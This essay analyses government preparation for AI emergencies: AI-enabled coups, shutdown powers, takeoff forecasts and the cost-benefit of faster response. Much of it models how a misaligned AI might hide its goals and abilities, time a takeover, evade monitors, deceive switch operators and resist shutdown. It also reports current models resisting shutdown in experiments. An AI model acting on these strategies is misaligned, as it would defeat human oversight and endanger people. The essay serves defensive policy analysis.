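Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers willing to shoot and clerks willing to process arrests, and sometimes enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could build a hidden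 loyalty into a model that becomes widely used. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

Emergency powers could help create the last of these. Suppose a president orders every frontier model shut down because of a real loss of control, but exempts the copies that the military and his own staff use. Congress, the courts, journalists and rival companies would lose access to the best models while he kept his. Even if the order was justified at first, it might still leave him with a dangerous advantage a month later.

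The law can guard against abuse by letting the government stop a model without letting it use the model, and a stop order should also apply to the government's own copies. But officials may be tempted to do more than stop a model. In February 2026, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get a less restricted version of Claude.

Another reply is that a weak government may be just as dangerous. Davidson and colleagues also worry that the heads of AI companies could use their own models before any outsider knew what those models could do. A shutdown order is one of the few ways to stop such a company. Since both a powerful president and an unchecked company could be dangerous, it makes sense to require more than one institution's consent to use the strongest systems, whether a company or the government runs them.

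Davidson and colleagues are writing about future AI systems, and much of the argument depends on what those systems will be able to do. Skeptics can fairly say that no AI system today can replace an army or a police force, but the laws that would govern future systems are being drafted now. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most powerful abilities.

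Training AI models to follow the law would help less if the law allowed abuses. A model that refused an openly illegal order might obey the same order after the president had signed a valid emergency declaration, just as many German officials treated the 1933 decree as ordinary law. To prevent this, developers could teach models that no emergency justifies cancelling an election or ignoring a court.

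The danger also weakens Posner and Vermeule's case for relying on politics. Public opinion and the need for cooperation restrained Truman and eventually removed Gandhi, but a leader with a large enough AI workforce would need fewer people to cooperate. This would weaken courts too, because judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings. Some limits would therefore have to be technical. For example, the computers that run the government's most powerful models could require keys from both the executive and an official who answers to Congress.

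## Would a misaligned AI foresee these preparations and disable them?

Most plans for an AI emergency are public, because legislators must debate them, courts must review them and staff must practice them. A misaligned AI capable enough to threaten a country could read them, work out which ones would stop it, and do nothing suspicious until it could get past them. Shutdown orders and standby equipment would then work against accidents and less capable systems but fail against the AI that worries people most.

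### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough. A weak AI cooperates because it gains more that way than from a fight it would lose. Past a certain level of ability, it can achieve its goals without cooperating and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, as *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, explains. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) quotes Bostrom's prediction that an unfriendly AI will show its nature only when "human opposition is ineffectual". Until then it may also hide some of its abilities, so that testers underrate it. If Bostrom is right, the first detectable sign will come too late for any countermeasure to work, so a faster response would not help.

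Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching a critical threshold. Officials would then face a much more intelligent AI than the one they had prepared for. How likely this is depends on how much smarter an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself, which is the central question of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

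Yudkowsky makes the argument most bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. To show how quickly AI can improve, he cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything humans had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He expects a misaligned AI to give no sign of its goals until it is nearly certain to win, and he thinks losing could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Defenders might not understand the attack even while watching it, just as someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not know why the air comes out cold.

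Danaher, a legal scholar, compares this reasoning to a defense of belief in God, that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. In both cases, evidence that would normally count against the belief no longer does. An AI that passes every safety test may be safe, but a deceptive one would pass them too. Danaher thinks this either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or greatly strengthens the case for alarm.

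Preparations have the same problem, since a successful drill wouldn't prove that they could stop an AI that was holding back. But that doesn't mean they would fail. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if an outcome is likely, people should be able to sketch roughly how it could happen. The host suggested Yudkowsky might reply that a far better chess program will beat you even though you can't say how. That is a good reason not to trust a list of blocked attacks. But a chess program can already move every piece it needs, while an AI on a server has to reach a hand-operated switch through some person or machine. Planners can at least look for those routes and close the ones they find.

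### Weaker systems will probably come first

The objection is about an AI that is almost sure to win. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that somewhat weaker AI systems would already have changed the world before the first superintelligent AI arrived, partly by improving computer security and testing the monitoring of their successors. He finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage after a fast takeoff. His optimism depends on those weaker systems, which could themselves turn against people or join forces.

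Carlsmith treats the decision to go rogue as a comparison between an AI's best rogue option and its best alternative. An employee tempted to hack the payroll system makes a similar comparison, weighing how much she could steal, how likely she is to succeed, what happens if she is caught, whether she minds stealing, and how much she likes her job. Most of these factors matter a great deal to an AI that might lose but hardly at all to one that can win easily in many different ways.

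Preparation makes an attack by a moderately powerful AI both less likely to succeed and less attractive to attempt. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) makes this argument about AI systems that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity. Such a system's behavior depends on how much it expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation.

OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 were weak in this sense. They did not wait until they were sure to win, and their activity set off an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A clear rule for stopping the test would probably have worked even if the agents had read it.

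In experiments, current models sometimes resist shutdown or recognize that they are in a test. This makes the objection less hypothetical, but it doesn't show that a superhuman system would have hostile goals or follow a long-term plan. Researchers noticed these behaviors, but a much more capable system might hide them better.

MIRI responds that nobody learns how to build a strong system safely by catching a medium-strength one. Yudkowsky also expects five more developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. If he is right, stopping an early system only delays the danger, though the delay could still be valuable if governments used it to restrict further development.

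### What a longer wait costs the AI

An AI that postpones its attack risks losing the chance to make one. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several ways this could happen. Further training could change the AI's goals. Its developers could abandon it for a better model, or because the company's board fired the chief executive. People may not care much whether one strange goal replaces another, but the change would be catastrophic for an AI pursuing the old goal. The essay therefore suggests that the least capable AI worth worrying about may be much weaker than in the usual scenarios.

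Suppose developers have a 10 percent chance each month of finding, retraining or retiring a particular misaligned model. The model then has a 53 percent chance of lasting six months and a 28 percent chance of lasting a year. A preparation that makes the model wait a year instead of six months nearly halves the chance that it ever acts, even if the model could easily defeat the preparation by then.

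The 10 percent monthly chance of discovery is the weak point in this calculation. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a race between AI systems' ability to evade monitors and people's ability to build better monitors with AI help. If the monitors fall behind, people may also lose the AI help they need to catch up. The chance of discovery would then fall toward zero, and waiting longer would mostly benefit the AI. MIRI adds that training a model against a detector of bad intentions teaches it partly to have better intentions and partly to hide bad ones.

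An AI might also accept being replaced. Danaher notes one of Bostrom's odder possibilities, in which an AI encourages its own destruction because it expects the engineers to build a similar system with similar goals. If developers replace a misaligned model with one trained the same way, they may do little to set back its goals. They need to find out where those goals came from before they train the replacement.

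### Controls and supplies it cannot easily reach

Knowing about a physical preparation is not enough to disable it. An AI on a server can't turn a hand-operated breaker, remove grain from a warehouse, destroy a printed plan for restarting the grid, or take a key from an official's safe. This is the best reply to the claim that public plans are useless, because it doesn't depend on the AI being ignorant or weak at planning.

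A switch that an AI can't operate still depends on people, and MIRI warns that "the human operators are not secure systems". The AI might deceive or persuade the technician at the switch. Crews also need to know which switch to use, and that information is usually on a computer. As robots take over more physical work, fewer things will be out of an AI's reach.

Dispersing authority helps if an AI has cut communications with the capital. Plant managers could have standing permission to disconnect from the network when they lose contact with the control room and see certain other signs of an attack. This would increase the risk of false alarms, since telephones also fail for ordinary reasons, as they did in Spain in 2025.

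Spreading emergency supplies across many sites helps them survive an attack by an AI, but an AI running in many places is harder to shut down. Suppose a country keeps supplies at 20 sites, and an AI has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one. If the sites don't share a weakness, the AI has only a 12 percent chance of disabling them all, and recovery needs only some of them to survive. A shutdown, however, has to stop every copy of the AI. If copies are running in 20 data centers and operators have a 90 percent chance of stopping each copy, they have the same 12 percent chance of stopping them all.

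### Acting now or waiting

A simple calculation shows how preparation could change the timing of an attack. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0, so that acting now is worth its present chance of success, *a*. If it waits, it has a chance *s* of lasting until a better opportunity and a chance *q* of succeeding then. It acts now if

*a* > *s* × *q*

Suppose the AI has a 0.6 chance of success if it acts today. If it waits, it has a 0.5 chance of lasting until a later attempt and then a 0.9 chance of success, so its overall chance is 0.45 and it acts now. If people have already made preparations that cut today's chance to 0.2, it waits.

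Suppose an AI's chance of success today is 0.4. Waiting is still worth 0.45, so it waits. Then the government announces that within a year every large data center will have disconnect switches that only people can operate. The AI expects this to cut its later chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, which lowers the value of waiting to 0.15. That is less than 0.4, so the AI acts before the program is finished.

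| Situation | Acting now | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.6 | 0.45 | Acts |
| Preparation already in place | 0.2 | 0.45 | Waits |
| No program announced | 0.4 | 0.45 | Waits |
| Program announced but unfinished | 0.4 | 0.15 | Acts |
| Quick measures in place before the announcement | 0.1 | 0.15 | Waits |

States sometimes behave like the AI that reacts to the announcement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies research on the causes of war to conflicts between people and AI. A country that expects a rival to grow stronger may attack while it still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Goldstein mostly worries that people would strike early, because AI keeps improving. But he also counts an off switch as a shift in power, since an AI that accepts one becomes weaker. Rapid shifts are more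 dangerous because they leave less time to find an alternative to conflict.

This isn't a good argument against preparing. If the AI was only waiting for a better chance to take over, the announcement lowers its overall chance of success from 0.45 to 0.4. More generally, an AI that judges its chances correctly picks the better of its two options, so making one of them worse can't raise its chance of winning. But the announcement does make an attack certain, when before there was an even chance that the AI would be gone before it attacked, and it leaves people less time to get ready.

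The announcement does far more harm if waiting was worth 0.45 for a peaceful reason, such as goals that the AI could partly reach by cooperating. It would then turn a system that was going to leave people alone into one with a 40 percent chance of taking over. A government putting switches in data centers would therefore have to make clear that it would not use them against a system that behaved well, and the AI might not believe it.

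Where they have a choice, governments should also finish the quick measures before they announce the slow ones. A developer can cut a model's internet access and restrict its tools within a day. If that lowers the AI's present chance of success to 0.1 before the government announces the slower program, acting early is no longer worthwhile for the AI.

These results assume that the AI chooses rationally and estimates its chances fairly well, as Carlsmith assumes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. An AI that greatly overestimated itself might attack in every row of the table. The results also assume that failure is no worse for the AI than never trying. If it valued a failed attack at −0.5, an attack with a 0.6 chance of success would be worth only 0.4, and it would wait even if humans had made no preparations.

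Preparation already in place would make the AI wait only if the AI also expected to outgrow it. If the preparation cut the value of waiting to 0.15 as well, the AI would act now with its 0.2 chance of success, which would still be much better for people than a 0.6 chance. The AI would attack the announced program early only if it heard about the program, believed it would work and finish on time, and could act first. An AI that had read about the Strategic National Stockpile's masks might reasonably expect the program to be delayed.

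### Secrecy or deterrence?

Hiding a measure from an AI keeps the AI from planning around it, but also means the measure can't deter an attack. Suppose a government secretly installs the preparation that cuts the AI's present chance of a successful takeover from 0.6 to 0.2. The AI still believes its chance is 0.6, so it attacks, and it has an 80 percent chance of failing. If it had known about the measure, it would have waited and eventually succeeded 45 percent of the time. In this example secrecy makes a takeover much less likely, but it guarantees an attack, and even a failed attack could kill many people. The advantage also disappears if the AI discovers the measure, because it would then wait and hide what it knows.

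Publicity makes more sense when people expect to use the extra time well, or when the AI has a peaceful alternative it might choose. Goldstein writes that wars are more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffs may be unusually effective here because AI capabilities are hard to measure. For example, a government could claim to have a shutdown system that it hadn't finished. But the bluff would fail against an AI that could read the contractor's email, and it would also mislead the public.

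It is probably best to disclose that the preparations exist but keep some details secret. Inspectors can announce that they make surprise visits without saying when or where. A law can provide for several officials to hold shutdown keys without naming them. The AI would then know that an early attack is risky but not exactly what it had to defeat. The secret details would have to stay off networked computers, and nobody could use an AI model to draft or check them. Only these details should be secret, because Cold War secrecy hid outdated plans and questionable powers from the people who might have fixed them. Legislators and auditors could read everything else on paper.

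Goldstein's analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power, and he says it doesn't extend to vastly stronger ones. Such a system would have no reason to bargain with people, so no announcement would deter it. A secret switch would help only if the system hadn't found it.

Deterrence may also be fragile below that level. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that a misaligned AI would place almost no value on the best peaceful alternative, since its values would have nearly nothing in common with ours. Such an AI would hold back only to wait for better odds. Deterring it would then be useful only if, in the meantime, people found it or made its later odds worse.

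## How much is faster response worth when the speed of AI progress is unknown?

A faster response to an AI emergency changes the outcome only if the warning window is longer than the new response time but shorter than the old one. Nobody knows how long the window would be, but a simple model can show what a saved day is worth under different guesses about its length.

### What a saved day is worth

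A response succeeds if the warning window, *W*, is longer than the response time, *R*. To value a preparation that shortens *R*, multiply the chance of an emergency by the rise in the chance of success and by the loss that a success averts. Then subtract upkeep, false alarms and the expected harm from abuse. For one year:

value = *p* × [P(*W* > *R*₁) − P(*W* > *R*₀)] × *L* − *U* − *F* − *A*

Here *p* is the chance of an emergency that year, *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the response times before and after the preparation, and *L* is the loss averted. *U*, *F* and *A* are the yearly costs of upkeep, false alarms and abuse.

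Suppose the window is equally likely to close on any day that it is still open. *W* then has an exponential distribution, so if the window lasts *m* days on average, the chance that it lasts longer than *R* days is e^(−R/m). The table shows the chance of success for three values of *m*, and the last column treats the three values as equally likely.

| Response time | Average window 2 days | Average window 60 days | Average window 2 years | All three equally likely |
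|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0 percent | 5 percent | 78 percent | 28 percent |
| 30 days | 0 percent | 61 percent | 96 percent | 52 percent |
| 7 days | 3 percent | 89 percent | 99 percent | 64 percent |
| 1 day | 61 percent | 98 percent | nearly 100 percent | 86 percent |
| 1 hour | 98 percent | nearly 100 percent | nearly 100 percent | 99 percent |

If windows for action last two days on average, cutting response time from 180 days to 30 achieves almost nothing, because both are far too slow. If they last two years on average, cutting it from a week to an hour adds only one percentage point to the chance of responding in time, because a week is already fast enough. For a response that takes *R* days, saving one more day helps most if the average window is also about *R* days.

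The value of saving a given number of days can therefore vary greatly, depending on what other preparations are in place. If all three windows are equally likely, cutting 29 days from a 180-day response raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points, while cutting them from a 30-day response raises it by 34. Officials who judged each preparation separately, by how much it would improve today's slow response, might reject several that would be well worth making together.

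Suppose the chance of an emergency is 0.1 percent a month, or about 1.2 percent a year, and a successful response averts a loss of $1 trillion. Cutting the response time from 30 days to one is then worth about $4.1 billion a year before costs. Upkeep might cost $1 billion a year. If officials also wrongly stopped a major AI service once every hundred months, at a cost of $10 billion each time, that would add $1.2 billion a year and leave a net benefit of $1.9 billion. If the preparation also raised the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar abuse of power by 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel that remaining benefit.

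These figures are invented, and *p* is the hardest to replace with a real estimate. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). According to the same article, even most people who worry about such disasters think they are more likely to be a few years away.

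The model also assumes that the preparation works when needed, so every figure would be lower if readiness decayed. It treats the window as random, but a misaligned AI might study what people had prepared before choosing when to act.

### What false alarms do to the calculation

A fast response leaves little time to check whether an alarm is real. Suppose the monthly chance of an emergency is again 0.1 percent, and monitors catch 95 percent of emergencies but raise a false alarm in 1 percent of months. Over 100,000 months, they would catch 95 of 100 emergencies and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of the alarms would be real.

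Stopping the AI system at every alarm is therefore worthwhile only if the loss averted is more than about 11.5 times the cost of stopping, assuming that stopping always works. A one-day response succeeds 86 percent of the time in the equal-weight case, so the loss has to be about 13 times the cost. A 30-day response succeeds less often, so the loss has to be about 22 times the cost.

Officials could check first. Suppose a three-day check dismisses 90 percent of false alarms and confirms 95 percent of real ones. Nearly half of the confirmed alarms would then be real, but a one-day response would take four days, and its chance of success would fall from 86 to 69 percent. The alternative is to pause the system during the check. If the pause costs a tenth as much as a full stop and takes effect as quickly, the best policy depends on the stakes as follows:

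| Loss averted, as a multiple of the cost of a full stop | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 | Ignore the alarm |
| 3 to 7 | Check, then stop the system if the alarm is confirmed |
| 7 to about 190 | Pause the system during the check, then stop it if the alarm is confirmed |
| More than about 190 | Stop the system fully without checking |

Pausing is the best choice over a wide range. Skipping the check makes sense only when the possible loss is enormous, because the only benefit is acting on the 5 percent of real emergencies that the check would wrongly dismiss.

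Better monitors would help more than any of these policies. If monitors raised false alarms in 0.1 percent of months instead of 1 percent, about half of all alarms would be real, and staff would take them more seriously.

### How fast could takeoff be?

Estimates of takeoff speed are of limited use in choosing between the three windows, because they measure different things and none measures the warning window.

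In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modeled how much progress better software alone would bring once AI had taken over all AI research. They gave about a 60 percent chance that it would bring more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would bring more than ten years of progress in that time.

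One of the model's inputs is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, an estimate based partly on interviews. A co-author later agreed in the comments that the true uncertainty was far wider than the model's range. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) studies the same stage using the returns to research effort, *r*, which compares the benefit of extra research labor with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, but if it is above 1, each improvement adds enough automated labor to make the next one come sooner. Earlier research on three areas of AI gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

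Chan and colleagues use the averages behind those estimates to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes that AI has taken over all AI research, which hasn't happened. The uncertainty ranges for *r* span about 0.4 to 3.2. Some of the authors work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them better information but also an interest in how governments respond. Chan and colleagues conclude that preparations must be made in advance because ordinary policymaking couldn't keep up. But they warn that a badly designed power could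 let a government slow down every company except a favored one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's AI systems are good enough to keep speeding up their own development without more researchers or computers. They track two effects of better algorithms, which make further improvements easier or harder to find and also produce more capable AI that helps find them. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent through both effects combined.

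To test this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, and estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent and rising. Two of them had already called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

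The two papers are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the research, and Chan and colleagues calculate what could happen once AI does all of it.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when AI will reach milestones and how fast it will improve afterwards. One milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

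Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. His median for AGI, or roughly human-level AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 that August, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that he had moved up his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

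These forecasts relied on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what task length would count as full automation. It added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They were responding to a METR report published five days earlier, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers had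 spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Other evidence suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This seriously challenges forecasts based on tests, but Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

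In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This seems right, because a program that takes three years to build can't keep up with forecasts that shift by a year or more within months.

### What the disagreement changes

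If AI ever progressed at Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace, it would advance as much during a 180-day response as it now does in five years, and as much during a 30-day response as it now does in about ten months. By the time officials finished dealing with one model, its developer could easily have replaced it with a much stronger one.

But takeoff speed doesn't by itself determine how much warning there is. Even if AI is improving slowly, a single incident can be over in days, as the attack on Hugging Face was. A fast takeoff could also come with long notice if companies had to report how much of their research was done by AI, since the acceleration would take months to build up.

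The table shows how much two preparations would raise the chance of success for people with different beliefs about the window.

| Chance given to average windows of 2 days, 60 days and 2 years | Cutting the response from 180 days to 30 | Cutting it from 30 days to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 80 percent | 19.8 points | 12.9 points |
| One-third each | 24.5 points | 34.1 points |
| 80, 10 and 10 percent | 7.4 points | 52.7 points |

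People who expect long windows for responding gain most from the first cut in response time, which a government might achieve by passing a law in advance. The second cut requires tested switches and staff on call at night, and it is the more valuable one for people who expect short windows. They also need the law, because the switches can't produce a one-day response while officials are waiting for legal authority. The dispute about takeoff therefore affects how much to spend on the second cut more than whether to make the first.

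### What faster vaccines are worth

Researchers have made similar calculations for pandemics, with much better data. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) modeled what would have happened if vaccination had begun 100 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, instead of about 330. It estimated that this would have prevented 8.3 million deaths, which is about 36,000 for each day gained, and valued the years of life saved at about $14 trillion. With more investment in manufacturing and health systems, the estimate rose to 11 million deaths prevented.

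Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated the value of preparing for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. They put the expected losses from pandemics at more than $800 billion a year. In their plan, governments would spend $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards on factories and supplies, enough to make vaccines for 70 percent of the world's people within six months. They estimated a net gain of more than $400 billion in present value, which gives later gains and costs less weight than immediate ones.

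The $14 trillion figure is much larger mainly because it is for a pandemic that did happen. In the formula, Barnsley and colleagues set *p* at 1 and leave out the cost of being ready. If a pandemic like COVID-19 had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the same speed would be worth about $280 billion a year before costs. Advocates of AI preparation who quote only the damage from a catastrophe also leave out its probability and the cost of being ready.

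The value of a faster response is harder to estimate for AI because there is no long record of past emergencies on which to base *p*. The losses may also follow a different pattern. In a pandemic people die every day, so a vaccine that arrives a month late still saves many lives. In the warning-window model, a response that arrives a day late is worth nothing. That may be realistic for an AI system that has spread too widely to be recalled, but an AI accident that disables hospitals would be more like a pandemic, and every hour saved would help.

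Vaccine factories are also hard to use against political opponents. A shutdown power is easier to abuse, and the harm from that abuse could be the largest term in the formula.

### Paying for the option to act

An option is the right to do something later without the obligation to do it. It is valuable when people expect to know more before they have to decide. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that advanced AI will need strict regulation. Regulation costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Regulating now is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10, or −5. Spending 1 unit on the ability to regulate later, and using it only if the danger appears, is worth 0.05 × (100 − 10) − 1, or 3.5.

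The option is worth less if the warning may come too late. If the government could act in time in only half of the dangerous cases, the option would be worth 1.25. If it could act in time in fewer than about 22 percent of them, the option wouldn't cover its cost. The case for waiting therefore depends on a fast response.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) build a strategy for AI on this idea. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, and Winter also co-wrote the paper on intelligence explosions. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend a lot on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its effects well, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that building the necessary institutions takes years.

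Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend would help officials learn about a danger and understand it. Developers would report test results and security measures to the government, and the law would protect employees who warned officials. Agencies would test models themselves, hire more experts, and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. They would also update the legal definition of a frontier model as technology changed. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

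One objection is that a regulator with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit this risk but reply that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that a duty to share information gives little scope for abuse. Critics may also say that agencies escape democratic control if they can rewrite rules quickly. Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government is more likely to panic and do something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a rushed national project.

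Supporters of private regulation might ask why the government needs this capacity. Winter and Bullock point out that the best-known plans for private regulators still need a competent public office to license those regulators. Advocates of immediate strict rules object that waiting for evidence is reckless when the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have been bad at predicting technology, so rules written early often turn out useless or harmful. They also doubt that holding back AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would keep developing it. They argue that a ban has no realistic chance of passing soon, so even its supporters should back Winter and Bullock's measures in the meantime. These are fair points, but they don't settle the worry about timing.

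Winter and Bullock take the risk of concentrated power most seriously, so they leave wider emergency powers, such as a broader Defense Production Act, out of their plan. The government's dispute with Anthropic showed them the difficulty. Officials seemed to be misusing emergency powers to punish a company, but in a real emergency a government might need to force a developer to change a dangerous model.

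Better information speeds up detection and makes decisions easier, but without those powers, even a government that understood the danger perfectly might have to wait months for a legislature to act, unless existing law already allowed it to respond. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold of the same institute called for "well-defined government response capabilities, in place before the next major incident", according to LawAI's website.

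Their argument about money is also too loose. They write that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. If the stakes are as high as they assume, this reasoning could justify nearly any program that does no harm. It doesn't help a government choose between a night shift at the testing agency and another warehouse, a choice it may face even when it has enough money, because engineers are scarce and officials' attention is limited.

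A power to order a short pause that lapses unless reviewers support it might be a reasonable substitute for the wider powers that Winter and Bullock leave out. It would remove most of the delay from waiting for legislation, and the false-alarm calculation favors a pause across a wide range of stakes.
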